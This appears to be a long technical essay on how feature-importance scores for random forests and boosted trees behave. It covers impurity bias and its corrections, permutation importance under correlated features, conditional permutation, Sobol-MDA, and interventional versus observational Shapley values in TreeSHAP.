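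This problem affected the forest as well as the score, although it is usually described as a defect in the score. At the strongest signal, the forest misclassified 40 percent of new cases, whereas a rule using only the informative feature would have misclassified 30 percent. A forest built with statistical tests that allow for the number of categories misclassified 34 percent. The original forest was splitting on useless features, and the scores correctly reflected this. They were misleading only as a guide to which features were associated with the outcome.

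More data helps less than one might hope. Zhou and Hooker ran a similar simulation with 1,000 cases and limited the trees to a depth of five. With a numerical outcome, the informative two-category feature had to shift the average by more than 0.6 standard deviations of the noise before it ranked first. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, prove that the bias can persist with unlimited data. Their example is

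Y = X + Z + ε

where X is continuous, Z is either −1 or 1, and all three terms are independent with variance 1. X and Z matter equally, but fully grown trees give X two-thirds of the total score and Z one-third. A branch can split on Z only once, so all the later splits that fit the noise must use X.

Records from 306 bladder cancer patients, with 425 features, prompted this research. Cancer stage, a well-established predictor of survival, had only three levels in these data, while nearly all the other features were continuous measurements of small RNA molecules. Across 50 runs of a random forest, the median rank of stage was 36th.

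### Corrections

One way to remove the bias is to estimate and subtract it. An early method added fake features to the data, each with the same structure as a real one but no information, and subtracted the fake feature's score from the real one's, but this was slow. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, describe a version that takes little more time than computing the ordinary score, and report that it does not favor features with more categories.

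Another approach is to measure the drops on cases that the tree did not train on. Splits that merely fit noise then do harm about as often as good, and Zhou and Hooker prove that under their correction a useless feature scores zero on average. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, developed a similar score from out-of-bag cases. They also give an upper limit on the total expected score of useless features that are independent of the useful ones. It is proportional to

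d log(np)/m

where d is the maximum depth of the trees and m is the smallest number of cases allowed in a final group. Raising the minimum from 1 case to 20 can therefore do a good deal of the work without any new software, at some possible cost in accuracy.

Klusowski showed that a regression tree is equivalent to a linear regression in which each split becomes a variable recording whether a case went left, went right or never reached the node. Agarwal and colleagues use this result to prove that a feature's impurity score, divided by the variance of the outcome, is the R² of a regression that uses only that feature's splits. Their method, MDI+, replaces this regression with one that shrinks its coefficients, adds the original feature as a straight-line term and checks the fit on left-out cases. In two studies of cancer data, the modified model predicted about 5 percent better than the forest,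 and its top genes were more stable. This is an improvement for someone looking for genes, but the scores describe the modified model, not the original forest.

The simplest repair, from Li and Melikechi, is to add a tiny random number to every categorical value before training. Categories remain distinct, but each feature now offers as many splits as a continuous one. In simulations with 200 cases, 50 independent features and linear effects, the change raised the share of comparisons in which a relevant feature outscored an irrelevant one from 80 to 94 percent. In the bladder cancer data, the median rank of stage rose from 36th to first. Across 51 other datasets, prediction error stayed essentially the same.

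They also tested the method on the 155 hepatitis patients whose records Breiman had used. They added a shuffled copy of each of the 19 features and applied a selection procedure meant to keep false selections to about 10 percent. With ordinary forest scores, the procedure selected the shuffled copies of all six continuous features. With the added noise it selected none. (Breiman's ranking of ascites and albumin came from shuffling, not impurity, so this result does not count against it.)

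Adding noise spreads the bias more evenly across features but doesn't remove it. In the X and Z example, each feature gets half of the total importance, so their order is right, but with fully grown trees each importance is 1.5 instead of the correct 1.

None of these corrections shows how to divide credit between features that interact or overlap. If we score the two exclusive-or trees on new data, one still gives the features 0 and 0.25 and the other gives them 0.25 and 0, because there was no noise to remove. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) addresses overlap by weighting the cases in each node so that a candidate feature is less correlated with the others. If this worked perfectly in the running example, X2 would score zero. That would be a good answer to a question about conditional association, but it would require training a forest in an unusual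 way, and most people want to understand the forest they already have.

### Boosted trees

Boosting programs usually call the score gain. *ZKBoost* (2026), a paper on verifying how a model was trained, gives the formula used by XGBoost, one of the most popular of these programs:

gain = ½ [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ)] − γ

G_L and G_R are the sums of the first derivatives of the loss over the cases on each side of the split, and H_L and H_R are the sums of the second derivatives. The constant λ shrinks the predictions, and γ is a fixed amount subtracted from the gain of each split. When the loss is squared error and both constants are zero, the gain is half the drop in total squared error. Because each new tree fits only what the earlier trees left unexplained, a feature's score also depends on when the program used it.

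Gain has the same upward bias. *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (2023) points out that a split on a useless feature should have zero gain on average, but the gain calculated on the training data is never negative. Its corrected gain averaged zero for two useless features over 1,000 simulations. The bias towards continuous features seems milder in boosting than in forests. In Li and Melikechi's simulations, XGBoost ranked features better than an ordinary forest, and adding noise to the categories made little difference.

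Boosting may also have its own problem with correlated features. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that the feature chosen first from a correlated group keeps an advantage in later trees. They simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single XGBoost model, one feature took a growing share of its group's importance, but the share stayed flat when they averaged separately trained models. They measured importance mainly with Shapley values, so the result may not carry over exactly to gain. The proposed mechanism is also open to doubt, because when a tree removes part of one feature's signal, relatively more of the others' should remain for the next tree. Their largest single model predicted worse than the alternatives, so overfitting may partly explain the result.

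*CRAFT-GBM* (2026) deals with masking by recording each feature's best possible first split in every round, even when the model splits on another feature. In the first round of the running example, the best split on X2 achieves 81 percent of the gain of the best split on X1. Ordinary gain importance would add nothing to X2's score for that split. The new record shows more about which features could have been useful, but it is even further from describing what the finished model does.

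### Using an impurity ranking

Impurity importance records which features the trees split on during training and how much those splits improved the fit to the training data. Sometimes a developer needs this information. For example, if someone has left patient ID numbers in a dataset, a high score for the ID column is a warning that the forest is memorizing cases. The same score would not be evidence that ID numbers are related to the disease.

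Impurity importance is a weaker guide to the fitted function, since two ensembles can make identical predictions but rank features differently. It is also a poor estimate of association unless the trees are shallow or the analyst has corrected for noise, and even then correlated features may split the importance arbitrarily. Analysts can check a ranking by retraining the forest with a different number of candidate features per split and a larger minimum group size. If the ranking changes but accuracy barely does, the ranking came from the settings.

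The ranking of neutron-star measurements described earlier used this score. All the features were continuous, so the bias towards features with many categories is not a concern. But a star's mass, radius and tidal deformability are physically related. The high scores of the radii show that they were useful for splitting in this forest, but don't measure how well the forest could have done with the other measurements instead.

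## What does permutation importance measure?

Calculating impurity importance never involves changing an input, but calculating permutation importance does. It measures how much worse a trained model predicts after we shuffle one feature's values among the cases. Breiman's hepatitis ranking used it, and it works with any predictive model, not just tree ensembles. The steps are:

1. Run the trained model on a set of cases and record its average error.
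2. Shuffle feature j's values among the cases and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered cases and record the error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.

Shuffling the albumin levels in a dataset keeps each value realistic but gives most patients someone else's. In the running example, the fitted function predicts Y with an error of 1. Once we shuffle X1, the function returns another case's value, X1′, and the error is the variance of X1 + ε − X1′, which is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. X1 therefore scores 3 − 1 = 2. Shuffling X2 changes no prediction, so X2 scores 0.

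### Three versions in common software

In *MDA for random forests*, Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) examined the code of four random forest packages, each with about half a million users in 2020, and found three different definitions of permutation importance.

| Version | Cases used | Error measured for | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | a separate test set | the whole forest | scikit-learn, randomForestSRC |
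| Out-of-bag, per tree | those each tree did not train on | each tree, then averaged | randomForest, ranger, randomForestSRC |
| Out-of-bag, per forest | those each tree did not train on | the trees' averaged prediction | randomForestSRC |

The second version is Breiman's original. The randomForest package also divides the result by its standard deviation, which Bénard and colleagues consider questionable. For a feature with almost no influence, that standard deviation is close to zero, so dividing by it can produce a high score.

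The per-forest version gives a different score from the per-tree version. The program shuffles the feature separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions for a case before it calculates the error. Suppose every tree in the running example returns X1. After the shuffles, each tree returns a different random value, and over many trees these average out to zero. Predicting zero for every case gives an error of 2, so X1 scores 2 − 1 = 1, compared with 2 in the per-tree version.

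### What the scores converge to

Bénard and colleagues worked out what each version approaches as the amount of data grows, assuming that the forest learns the true function m. The first two versions approach A + B + C, and the per-forest version approaches A + C, where

A = E[Var(m(X) | other features)]

B = E[Var(m(X′) | other features)]

C = E[(E[m(X) | other features] − E[m(X′) | other features])²]

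X′ is the case with feature j replaced by a random draw from that feature's overall distribution. A is the explained variance we lose by removing the feature, which equals its refit importance under squared error. B is the same calculation, but ignores the feature's dependence on the others. C measures how far shuffling the feature moves the function's average output when the other features stay fixed. C is zero if the features are independent and grows as they become more dependent. Bénard and colleagues found no clear interpretation of it.

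In the running example, A is 0.19 and B is 1 for X1. If we know only X2, the average output is 0.9 × X2 before shuffling and 0 afterwards, so C is 0.81. The three terms add up to 2. Here C can be read as the part of X1's contribution that X2 could have supplied, since 0.81 is also the importance of X2 alone. For any function that adds up separate effects, A and C sum to B, so a feature's score doesn't depend on its correlation with the others. The per-forest scores are then half the other two versions' scores, and all three versions give the same ranking.

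Interactions change this. Let X1 and X2 be as before, let X3 be an independent standard normal feature, and let

Y = X1 × X2 + 1.5 × X3 + noise.

| Feature | A | B | C | First two versions | Per-forest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 (and likewise X2) | 0.19 | 1 | 2.43 | 3.62 | 2.62 |
| X3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 4.50 | 2.25 |

The first two versions rank X3 first, and the per-forest version ranks it last. Two analysts with the same forest could publish different rankings because they used different software. C can no longer be a share of the variance of X1 × X2, because C is 2.43 and that variance is only 1.81. In a similar example, Bénard and colleagues show that C exceeds A and B combined once the correlation passes about 0.71.

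### Inputs the forest never saw

These limits assume that the forest learns the true function everywhere, including at the shuffled inputs. This is a strong assumption because shuffling can create rare or impossible combinations of inputs. If a medical model includes both sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men. In the running example, the difference between X1 and X2 has a variance of 0.2, and shuffling X1 raises it to 2. More than half of the shuffled cases then have a wider gap between X1 and X2 than more than 95 percent of real cases do.

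Hooker and Mentch (*Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, 2019) tested how correlation between features affects permutation importance. They simulated 2,000 cases with ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a little noise. The first five had coefficients of 1, and the other five had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the features were independent except the first two, whose correlation was either 0 or 0.9. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions, and averaged the rankings over 50 simulations.

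With no correlation, all the methods ranked the features correctly. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear regressions still ranked everything correctly. A second experiment used 100 to 5,000 cases and gave the correlated pair coefficients of 0.8, so their average rank should have been 4, counting from the least important. At high correlation, their average rank fell as the sample grew but never went below 5.

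To find out why, they trained forests on 200 cases from a setup close to the running example, with y = x1 plus noise and a useless x2 that had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Where there were data, the forest's predictions correctly followed x1. Where one feature was high and the other low, there were hardly any data, and the predictions depended on both features. A tree has to place such a case in a group of training cases, and in those cases the features are usually both high or both low. Some trees therefore make a prediction that fits the case's x1, and others make one that fits its x2. The forest combines these predictions, so it depends on x2, but only where there are hardly any data to correct it.

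This explains why a useless feature gets importance, but not why two equally useful features both gain importance. Hooker and Mentch offer a second reason, which is that correlated features with similar effects produce a stronger joint signal, so the trees split on them more often.

A later study makes it possible to estimate how much of the problem is really extrapolation. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation and calculated a true score for the correlated features of 0.033, down from 0.167 without correlation. Their true score is for shuffling that preserves the relationship between the features. Under ordinary shuffling, the true function would score 0.167 at any correlation. The linear regressions and neural networks stayed close to 0.167, and the forests went above it. Borgonovo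 and colleagues describe the inflated scores as extrapolation error, but the linear model had learned the true function almost perfectly and had nothing to get wrong in the empty corners. The drop from 0.167 to 0.033 reflects a change of question. Only the forests' excess over 0.167 is an error of extrapolation. (It is unclear why these neural networks did well when Hooker and Mentch's did not.)

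Extrapolation can also lower a score. Bénard and colleagues trained a forest on 3,000 cases of a function that included the product of two features with a correlation of 0.9. Each feature should have scored 0.64 on their scale but scored only 0.24. The true product takes extreme values in the corners of the feature space that have no training data, but a forest can only average the outcomes it was trained on.

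That limitation also protects forests from the worst failures. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features to the Boston housing data, which cover 506 areas. The model explained about 92 percent of the variance in test cases, but shuffling the feature for residential zoning raised its squared error by about 220, while the variance of house values is only 84. Preserving the relationships between features cut the score to 0.72. The random forest's scores changed much less.

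The effect can still matter for forests on real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values after training the forest, but low when they shuffled them before training a new one. They warn that someone using the first ranking to choose features might keep temperature and discard the year, which the second ranking favors.

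### Is extrapolation a fault?

A forest's predictions for pregnant men are no use to someone studying the data, because they contain no information about patients. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2026) define extrapolation as drawing conclusions about a conditional quantity, such as an average outcome, at inputs outside the range the data can cover. They warn that it can invalidate those conclusions. A linear model's assumed formula determines its predictions at such inputs, but a forest has no such formula, so its predictions there depend on how the trees happened to split.

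But someone responsible for running the model may want to know how it handles these inputs. Suppose a laboratory mixes up the samples for one blood test, so that patients get one another's results while the rest of their records stay correct. Shuffling simulates this mistake. If it happened to X1 in the running example, the average error would triple, from 1 to 3. The model also makes predictions for unusual inputs, and if a forest responds to X2 at those inputs, a positive score for X2 correctly describes the forest. The score applies only to that forest, since an equally accurate one might respond differently.

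If the fitted function ignores a feature, shuffling that feature changes no prediction, so its permutation importance is exactly zero, however strongly it is correlated with other features. Impurity importance is not guaranteed to be zero in this case.

A feature can score zero even when the model uses it, because the score measures the change in error rather than the change in predictions. Suppose a badly trained model returns X1 + X3, where X3 is pure noise with variance 1. X3 adds noise to every prediction, which raises the model's error to 2. Shuffling X3 replaces one patient's noise with another's, so the error on new cases stays at 2 and X3 scores zero. Measuring how much the predictions change is therefore a better way to check whether a model uses a feature. Borgonovo and colleagues note that the average squared change is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the feature.

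For the best possible prediction function, a score of zero is also informative about the data. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions that make functional and conditional relevance agree, a feature scores zero exactly when it adds no information about Y beyond the other features. This contradicts the view of some authors that permutation importance can detect only marginal association because the shuffling ignores the other features. X2, for example, scores zero despite its clear marginal association with Y. However, the size of a score does not measure how much information a feature adds beyond the rest. X1 scores 2 however strongly it is correlated with X2, whereas its refit importance shrinks toward zero as the correlation grows.

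A useless feature will often score above zero because a real forest is not the best possible function. A significance test would help identify such features, but Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid one for ordinary permutation importance. A standard t-test produces too many false positives, particularly when features are highly correlated.

### Shuffling among similar cases

In 2008 Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among cases that are similar on the other features. Shuffling would then give a patient's albumin level only to someone with a similar amount of ascites, which would keep the altered records realistic.

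In the running example, conditional permutation replaces X1 with 0.9 × X2 plus fresh noise of variance 0.19. The old and new values share the part that X2 can predict and differ only in the rest, so the error rises by 2 × 0.19 = 0.38. X2 still scores 0. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that conditional permutation importance is always twice the refit importance when the error is squared and the function is the best possible predictor. Hooker and Mentch found similar agreement in a ten-feature simulation, where conditional permutation ranked the features in the same order as three methods that retrain the model.

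Conditional permutation largely solves the extrapolation problem, but it measures something different. Suppose that X2 is an exact copy of X1 and the fitted function still returns X1. Similar cases then have identical values of X1, so shuffling X1 among them changes nothing, and X1 scores zero even though the function uses no other feature. That score would badly mislead the laboratory worried about mixing up its samples.

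The method also needs a good estimate of how the features depend on one another. According to Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, Strobl's version works well up to about 500 cases but becomes too slow for larger datasets. Borgonovo and colleagues suggest a different approach:

1. Convert each feature to a normal distribution by rank.
2. Predict the feature from the others.
3. Shuffle only the prediction errors and add them back.
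4. Convert the result to the original scale.

The new values can't fall outside the feature's observed range. If the features' dependence follows a Gaussian copula, the altered cases have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. In the ten-feature simulation, using these values brought the linear and neural network scores close to 0.033. The forests' scores also moved toward 0.033 but varied more.

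Conditional permutation can also fail when data are scarce. In *FACT*, Chi, Fan and Lv (2023) simulated data with 30 features. X11 affected the outcome, but X2 was only correlated with another feature that had a strong effect. They counted how often each method ranked X2 above X11 in 100 runs.

| Cases and dependence | Impurity | Permutation | Conditional permutation | FACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
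| 60, weak | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 60, strong | 99 | 99 | 96 | 26 |
| 200, strong | 100 | 100 | 29 | 0 |

With strong dependence, ordinary permutation was wrong in nearly every run at both sample sizes. Conditional permutation was almost as bad with 60 cases but much better with 200. FACT, the paper's own method, trains forests to predict both the outcome and the feature from all the other features, and tests whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. It was the most reliable of the four methods in this setting, but it tests for conditional association and does not describe how a given forest behaves.

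### Removing a feature without retraining

Bénard and colleagues argue that most people who use permutation importance to choose a small set of predictors want term A. Their Sobol-MDA estimates it from an existing forest, without shuffling anything. To score feature j, the program sends each case down the tree, but at every split on j the case goes both left and right, so it may end up in several final groups. The new prediction is the average outcome of the training cases that ended up in all of the same groups. In effect, this erases the boundaries that depend on j. The score is the resulting rise in the forest's out-of-bag error, divided by the variance of Y.

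With enough data, this would give X1 a score of 0.19/2 = 0.095 in the running example, and X2 a score of 0. The method never makes predictions at impossible combinations of values, because the new prediction doesn't use the feature being scored. Sobol-MDA is also fast, since its running time doesn't depend on the number of features, while the time for retraining grows with the square of that number.

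Bénard and colleagues tested it on 1,000 cases with 200 features in five groups of 40. Features in the same group had a correlation of 0.8, and one feature from each group affected the outcome. The table gives the share of runs in which the top five features were the five that affected the outcome.

| Method | Correct top five |
|---|---|
| Sobol-MDA | 90% |
| Permutation, per forest | 33% |
| Permutation, per tree | 0% |
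| Refitting with repeated data splits | 0% |

The function in this test adds up five separate effects, so with unlimited data every method in the table would have found the right five. With limited data, the permutation scores failed because the 39 useless features correlated with the strongest predictor also scored highly. Refitting failed because repeatedly splitting the data made its estimates too noisy. The per-forest permutation score did better than the per-tree one, both here and when Bénard and colleagues used the scores to discard features one at a time from real datasets. Sobol-MDA did best on most of those datasets, though it had no significant advantage on one about prostate cancer.

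Like refit importance, Sobol-MDA gives low scores to two useful features that carry overlapping information. Bénard and colleagues accept this when the aim is a short list of predictors. If the aim is to show experts every influential feature, they consider ordinary permutation importance quite suitable for correlated features, as long as the features' effects are additive.

### Testing for extrapolation

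Ordinary permutation importance takes little compute, so it would help to know when it is good enough. Foote and Krizanc's TRIP test measures how far a forest has to extrapolate. A tree's prediction for a new case depends on the training cases in the leaf that the case reaches, and the test calculates the average distance between those training cases and the new one. This distance grows if shuffling a feature moves cases into regions with little data.

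Some distance is normal even when features are independent, so Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers to the data before training as a baseline. They shuffle the real feature and the random column in turn and compare the resulting distances case by case. They calculate a p-value by repeatedly swapping the "real" and "random" labels at random within each pair and counting how often the difference is as large as the observed one.

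One simulation had 500 cases and eight features, two of which were correlated at 0.75. The p-values for those two were at most about 0.0002, while the median p-values for the other six were well above 0.5. The test also worked for the sine and cosine of a random angle, which depend on each other but have zero correlation. In another simulation, six of the eight features formed two correlated groups of three. Ordinary permutation ranked the two independent features last, but conditional permutation ranked them first. The test gave low p-values to the six features whose scores were inflated. When the correlation within one of the groups was only 0.25, the scores were barely inflated and the p-values were unremarkable.

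A low p-value shows that shuffling has given the forest cases unlike its data, but it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. In the first simulation, the two correlated features had inflated scores, but they were also more useful than some of the others. Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional score as the true one, which suits a study of the data. Someone who wants to know how the forest handles mismatched inputs could take the same p-value as a sign that the shuffled cases include many such inputs.

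The test also breaks down when there are many features, because the distances between cases all become similar. In simulations with 50 to 150 cases, the p-values of dependent features rose as the number of features grew from 10 to 250, until the test could no longer detect them. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the features into a few summary variables. In prostate cancer data, they reduced 630 genes to seven combinations. The results were suggestive at best, with only 34 test cases, and the importance scores were for combinations of genes, not individual genes.

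## Do Shapley values describe the model or the data?

Shapley values divide credit among features that overlap or work together, which neither permutation importance nor refit importance is designed to do. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which we could add the features. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Machine learning researchers adopted it in the 2010s, and the popular software package SHAP calculates Shapley values for tree ensembles.

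### Dividing the credit for one prediction

A set of Shapley values explains a single prediction. It divides the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction among the features:

1. Start with the average prediction, as if we knew nothing about the case.
2. Reveal the case's features one at a time, in some order, and record how much the expected prediction changes at each step.
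3. Do this for every possible order and average each feature's changes.

Let v(S) be the expected prediction when we know only the features in the set S. With p features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With two features there are only two orders, so

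φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

In the exclusive-or example, the average output is 0.5. Suppose the two switches are in different positions, so the output is 1. Knowing one switch leaves the expected output at 0.5, so whichever switch we reveal second gets the whole increase of 0.5. Each switch comes second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25, which is a sensible way to divide the credit.

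Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with all four of these properties. The values add up to the full difference, features with interchangeable roles get equal values, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and when two models are added together, their Shapley values add too. The last property lets a program explain an ensemble one tree at a time.

Analysts rank features for the model as a whole by averaging each feature's absolute Shapley values over many cases. This average measures how far a feature typically moves the predictions, not whether it improves them. The badly trained model described earlier returns X1 + X3, where X3 is pure noise. X3 has zero permutation importance, but the Shapley ranking places it level with X1 because both features move the predictions equally far.

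### Two ways to leave a feature out

The formula needs v(S), but a trained model can't run with inputs missing, so the analyst has to decide how to fill them in. The interventional version draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The observational version draws them from cases that match this one on the known features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

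Many papers call these the marginal and conditional versions. "Interventional" refers to setting an input of the software and does not imply that changing the feature in the world would change the outcome.

In the running example, take a case with X1 = X2 = 1. The fitted function returns 1, and its average output is 0.

| Features known | None | X1 | X2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional v | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
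| Observational v | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when we know only X2. The interventional version then sets X1 to its overall average, 0, while the observational version uses the correlation to set it to 0.9. The interventional Shapley values are 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. The observational values are ½(1) + ½(0.1) = 0.55 for X1 and ½(0.9) + ½(0) = 0.45 for X2, although the function doesn't use X2.

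A stranger case is X1 = 0.5 and X2 = 1, which is not an unusual combination. The function returns 0.5, and the observational version gives 0.05 of this to X1 and 0.45 to X2, so 90 percent of the credit goes to a feature that has no effect on the output. The average absolute values for X1 and X2 across the population are 0.80 and 0 in the interventional version, and 0.50 and 0.36 in the observational one.

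We can also apply the formula to explained variance instead of single predictions, by letting v(S) be the reduction in squared error from knowing the features in S. In the running example, this gives 0.595 for X1 and 0.405 for X2, the same as their impurity scores in the idealized forest that picks its split features at random.

Shapley's four properties do not determine which version is right. They guarantee zero to a feature that never changes v, but in the observational version X2 does change v, from 0 to 0.9. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi proposed a stricter requirement called Dummy, under which a feature that never changes the model's output must get zero. Only the interventional version meets it.

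Dominik Janzing and colleagues also favor the interventional version. If we ask how a program's output depends on its inputs, we can set those inputs ourselves, so it doesn't matter that they tend to move together in the world. The groups led by Kjersti Aas and Christopher Frye wanted to account for the dependence between inputs. Frye's group objected that the interventional version evaluates the model on impossible cases, an objection critics also make to permutation importance.

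The disagreement is clearer when X2 is an exact copy of X1. Suppose one function returns X1 and another returns the average of X1 and X2. When both features are 1, the interventional values are 1 and 0 for the first function and 0.5 and 0.5 for the second. The observational values are 0.5 and 0.5 for both functions. No data could distinguish the two functions, so the observational version suits a scientist by treating them alike. A software tester can use the interventional version to see the difference.

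### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that neither version is better in general. They recommended the interventional version for explaining a particular model and the observational version for learning about the process behind the data. They supported this with linear models, for which the interventional value has a simple form:

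φ_j = β_j (x_j − μ_j)

Here β_j is the feature's coefficient and μ_j is its average. The observational version has no such shortcut because it requires the expected value of every missing feature given every possible set of known features. To make this calculation manageable, Chen and colleagues assumed that the features were jointly normal.

They first looked at how correlation redistributes credit, using the function x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 and a case where all three features equal 1. With independent features, both versions give values of 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.9, their observational values become 2.45 and 2.55, so x3 ends up barely ahead of x2 even though its coefficient is 50 percent larger. Their estimates also took longer to converge when the correlation was higher.

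Chen and colleagues next predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in NHANES, an American health survey. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional Shapley values assigned no credit to body mass index. Observational Shapley values assigned it some, and assigned less to the other features than the interventional values did, because body mass index is correlated with features the model used. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help reveal bias. If a lender leaves a protected attribute out of a model but the predictions still track it, the attribute will have observational values above zero. They acknowledge that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can find the same thing.

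They argued for the interventional version using loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten features to their averages, starting at the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, but the method guaranteed this result. In a linear model, setting a feature to its average lowers the score by exactly β_j (x_j − μ_j), which is the interventional value, so no other order could have lowered the score faster. The experiment illustrates what the interventional version measures but is not independent evidence that applicants would find it useful.

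The experiment that favors observational Shapley values is more informative. Using real gene activity data from patients with leukemia, Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. At each position in the ranked list of genes, observational Shapley values had found more of the 40 than interventional Shapley values had.

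This result depends on the Lasso's tendency to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest, which may include the gene that affects the response. Spreading credit across the group means that gene can still receive some. In the running example, the function already uses the right feature, so spreading credit would only give some to a wrong one. Chen and colleagues also found that an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated features during training, did about as well with interventional values. It took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours.

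They left models beyond linear ones to future work, and it is unclear how far their findings apply to tree ensembles. Forests share splits among correlated features, somewhat as the elastic net shares weight, while boosting may behave more like the Lasso. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive how unevenly an idealized model divides credit between equally useful features. With a correlation of 0.9, the favored feature gets just over five times as much credit as the other in boosting and all of the credit in the Lasso, but in a large forest the two shares are nearly equal. Their argument for forests is informal, and they report that real boosting is less extreme than the formula. If they are roughly right, an interventional ranking from a forest already spreads credit to some extent, and using a boosted model's ranking to search for genes requires more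 caution.

Frye's objection is also stronger for tree ensembles, because they extrapolate less predictably than linear models. Hooker and Mentch's forests responded to a useless feature only where data were scarce, so that feature's average interventional Shapley value would be above zero. That value would describe the forest accurately but would be misleading about the population.

"True to the data" also overstates what the observational version does, because it uses the model's predictions and not the outcomes. For the model that returns X1 + X3, it also assigns importance to X3, a noise feature that has no association with the outcome. The observational values show which features carry information about the predictions. They show which features carry information about the outcome only to the extent that the model predicts it well.

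### How TreeSHAP fills in the missing features

Calculating Shapley values directly for 30 features requires more than a billion values of v. TreeSHAP, by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, uses the structure of the trees to calculate Shapley values much faster. It has two variants.

The interventional variant draws values for the missing features from a background dataset. For each background case, it computes where the tree would send every mixture of that case and the case being explained. The running time grows with the number of background cases, and the SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000. The random error is about three times as large with 100 cases as with 1,000.

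The path-dependent variant needs no background data. It follows the branch the case would take at each split on a known feature. When the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the training cases. Its designers meant it to estimate the observational version.

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that path-dependent TreeSHAP can rank features differently for two trees that compute the same function. In the paper's example, there are two features between −1 and 1, and the output depends only on whether each is positive.

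| | X1 negative | X1 positive |
|---|---|---|
| X2 positive | output 1, 27% of cases | output 2, 39% of cases |
| X2 negative | output 2.03, 33% of cases | output 2.03, 1% of cases |

Tree A splits on X2 first and then splits the cases with positive X2 on X1. Tree B splits on X1 first and then splits both halves on X2. The first split reduces the variance by almost the same amount in both trees, from 0.203 to 0.160 in tree A and to 0.158 in tree B, so a small change in the training data could decide which tree the program grows.

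When X1 is negative and X2 is positive, the output is 1. The average output is 1.74, so the Shapley values must add up to −0.74. The last two columns of the table below give the average sizes of the Shapley values over all cases, which determine the ranking. The observational row assumes that only the sign of one feature carries information about the other.

| Method | X1, this case | X2, this case | X1, average size | X2, average size |
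|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree A | −0.490 | −0.250 | 0.331 | 0.260 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | −0.287 | −0.453 | 0.275 | 0.315 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 | 0.342 | 0.323 |
| Observational, either tree | −0.382 | −0.358 | 0.264 | 0.252 |

With the path-dependent variant, X1 matters more in tree A and X2 matters more in tree B, both for this case and overall. This happens because the variant mixes the observational and interventional versions, and the mixture depends on the order of the splits. When only the feature in the first split is known, the variant uses only the training cases that match it, as the observational version would. When only the other feature is known, it averages over both branches of the first split in their overall proportions, as the interventional version would.

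The same thing can happen in the running example. If a tree splits only on X1, the path-dependent values at X1 = X2 = 1 are 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. A tree that first splits very finely on X2 and then splits on X1 also returns X1 with enough data, but its path-dependent values at the same point are 0.55 for X1 and 0.45 for X2.

A method is implementation invariant if it always gives the same explanation for models that have the same output for every input. Interventional and observational Shapley values are implementation invariant, but path-dependent Shapley values and impurity importance are not, because they depend on how the trees were built. More training data would not fix this problem for path-dependent values, but it disappears when the features are independent, because they then estimate the interventional values. For CatBoost, a boosting program in which every node at the same level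 of a tree uses the same split, Filom and colleagues derive a formula that gives interventional values from the trained model alone, so there is no need to choose a small background dataset.

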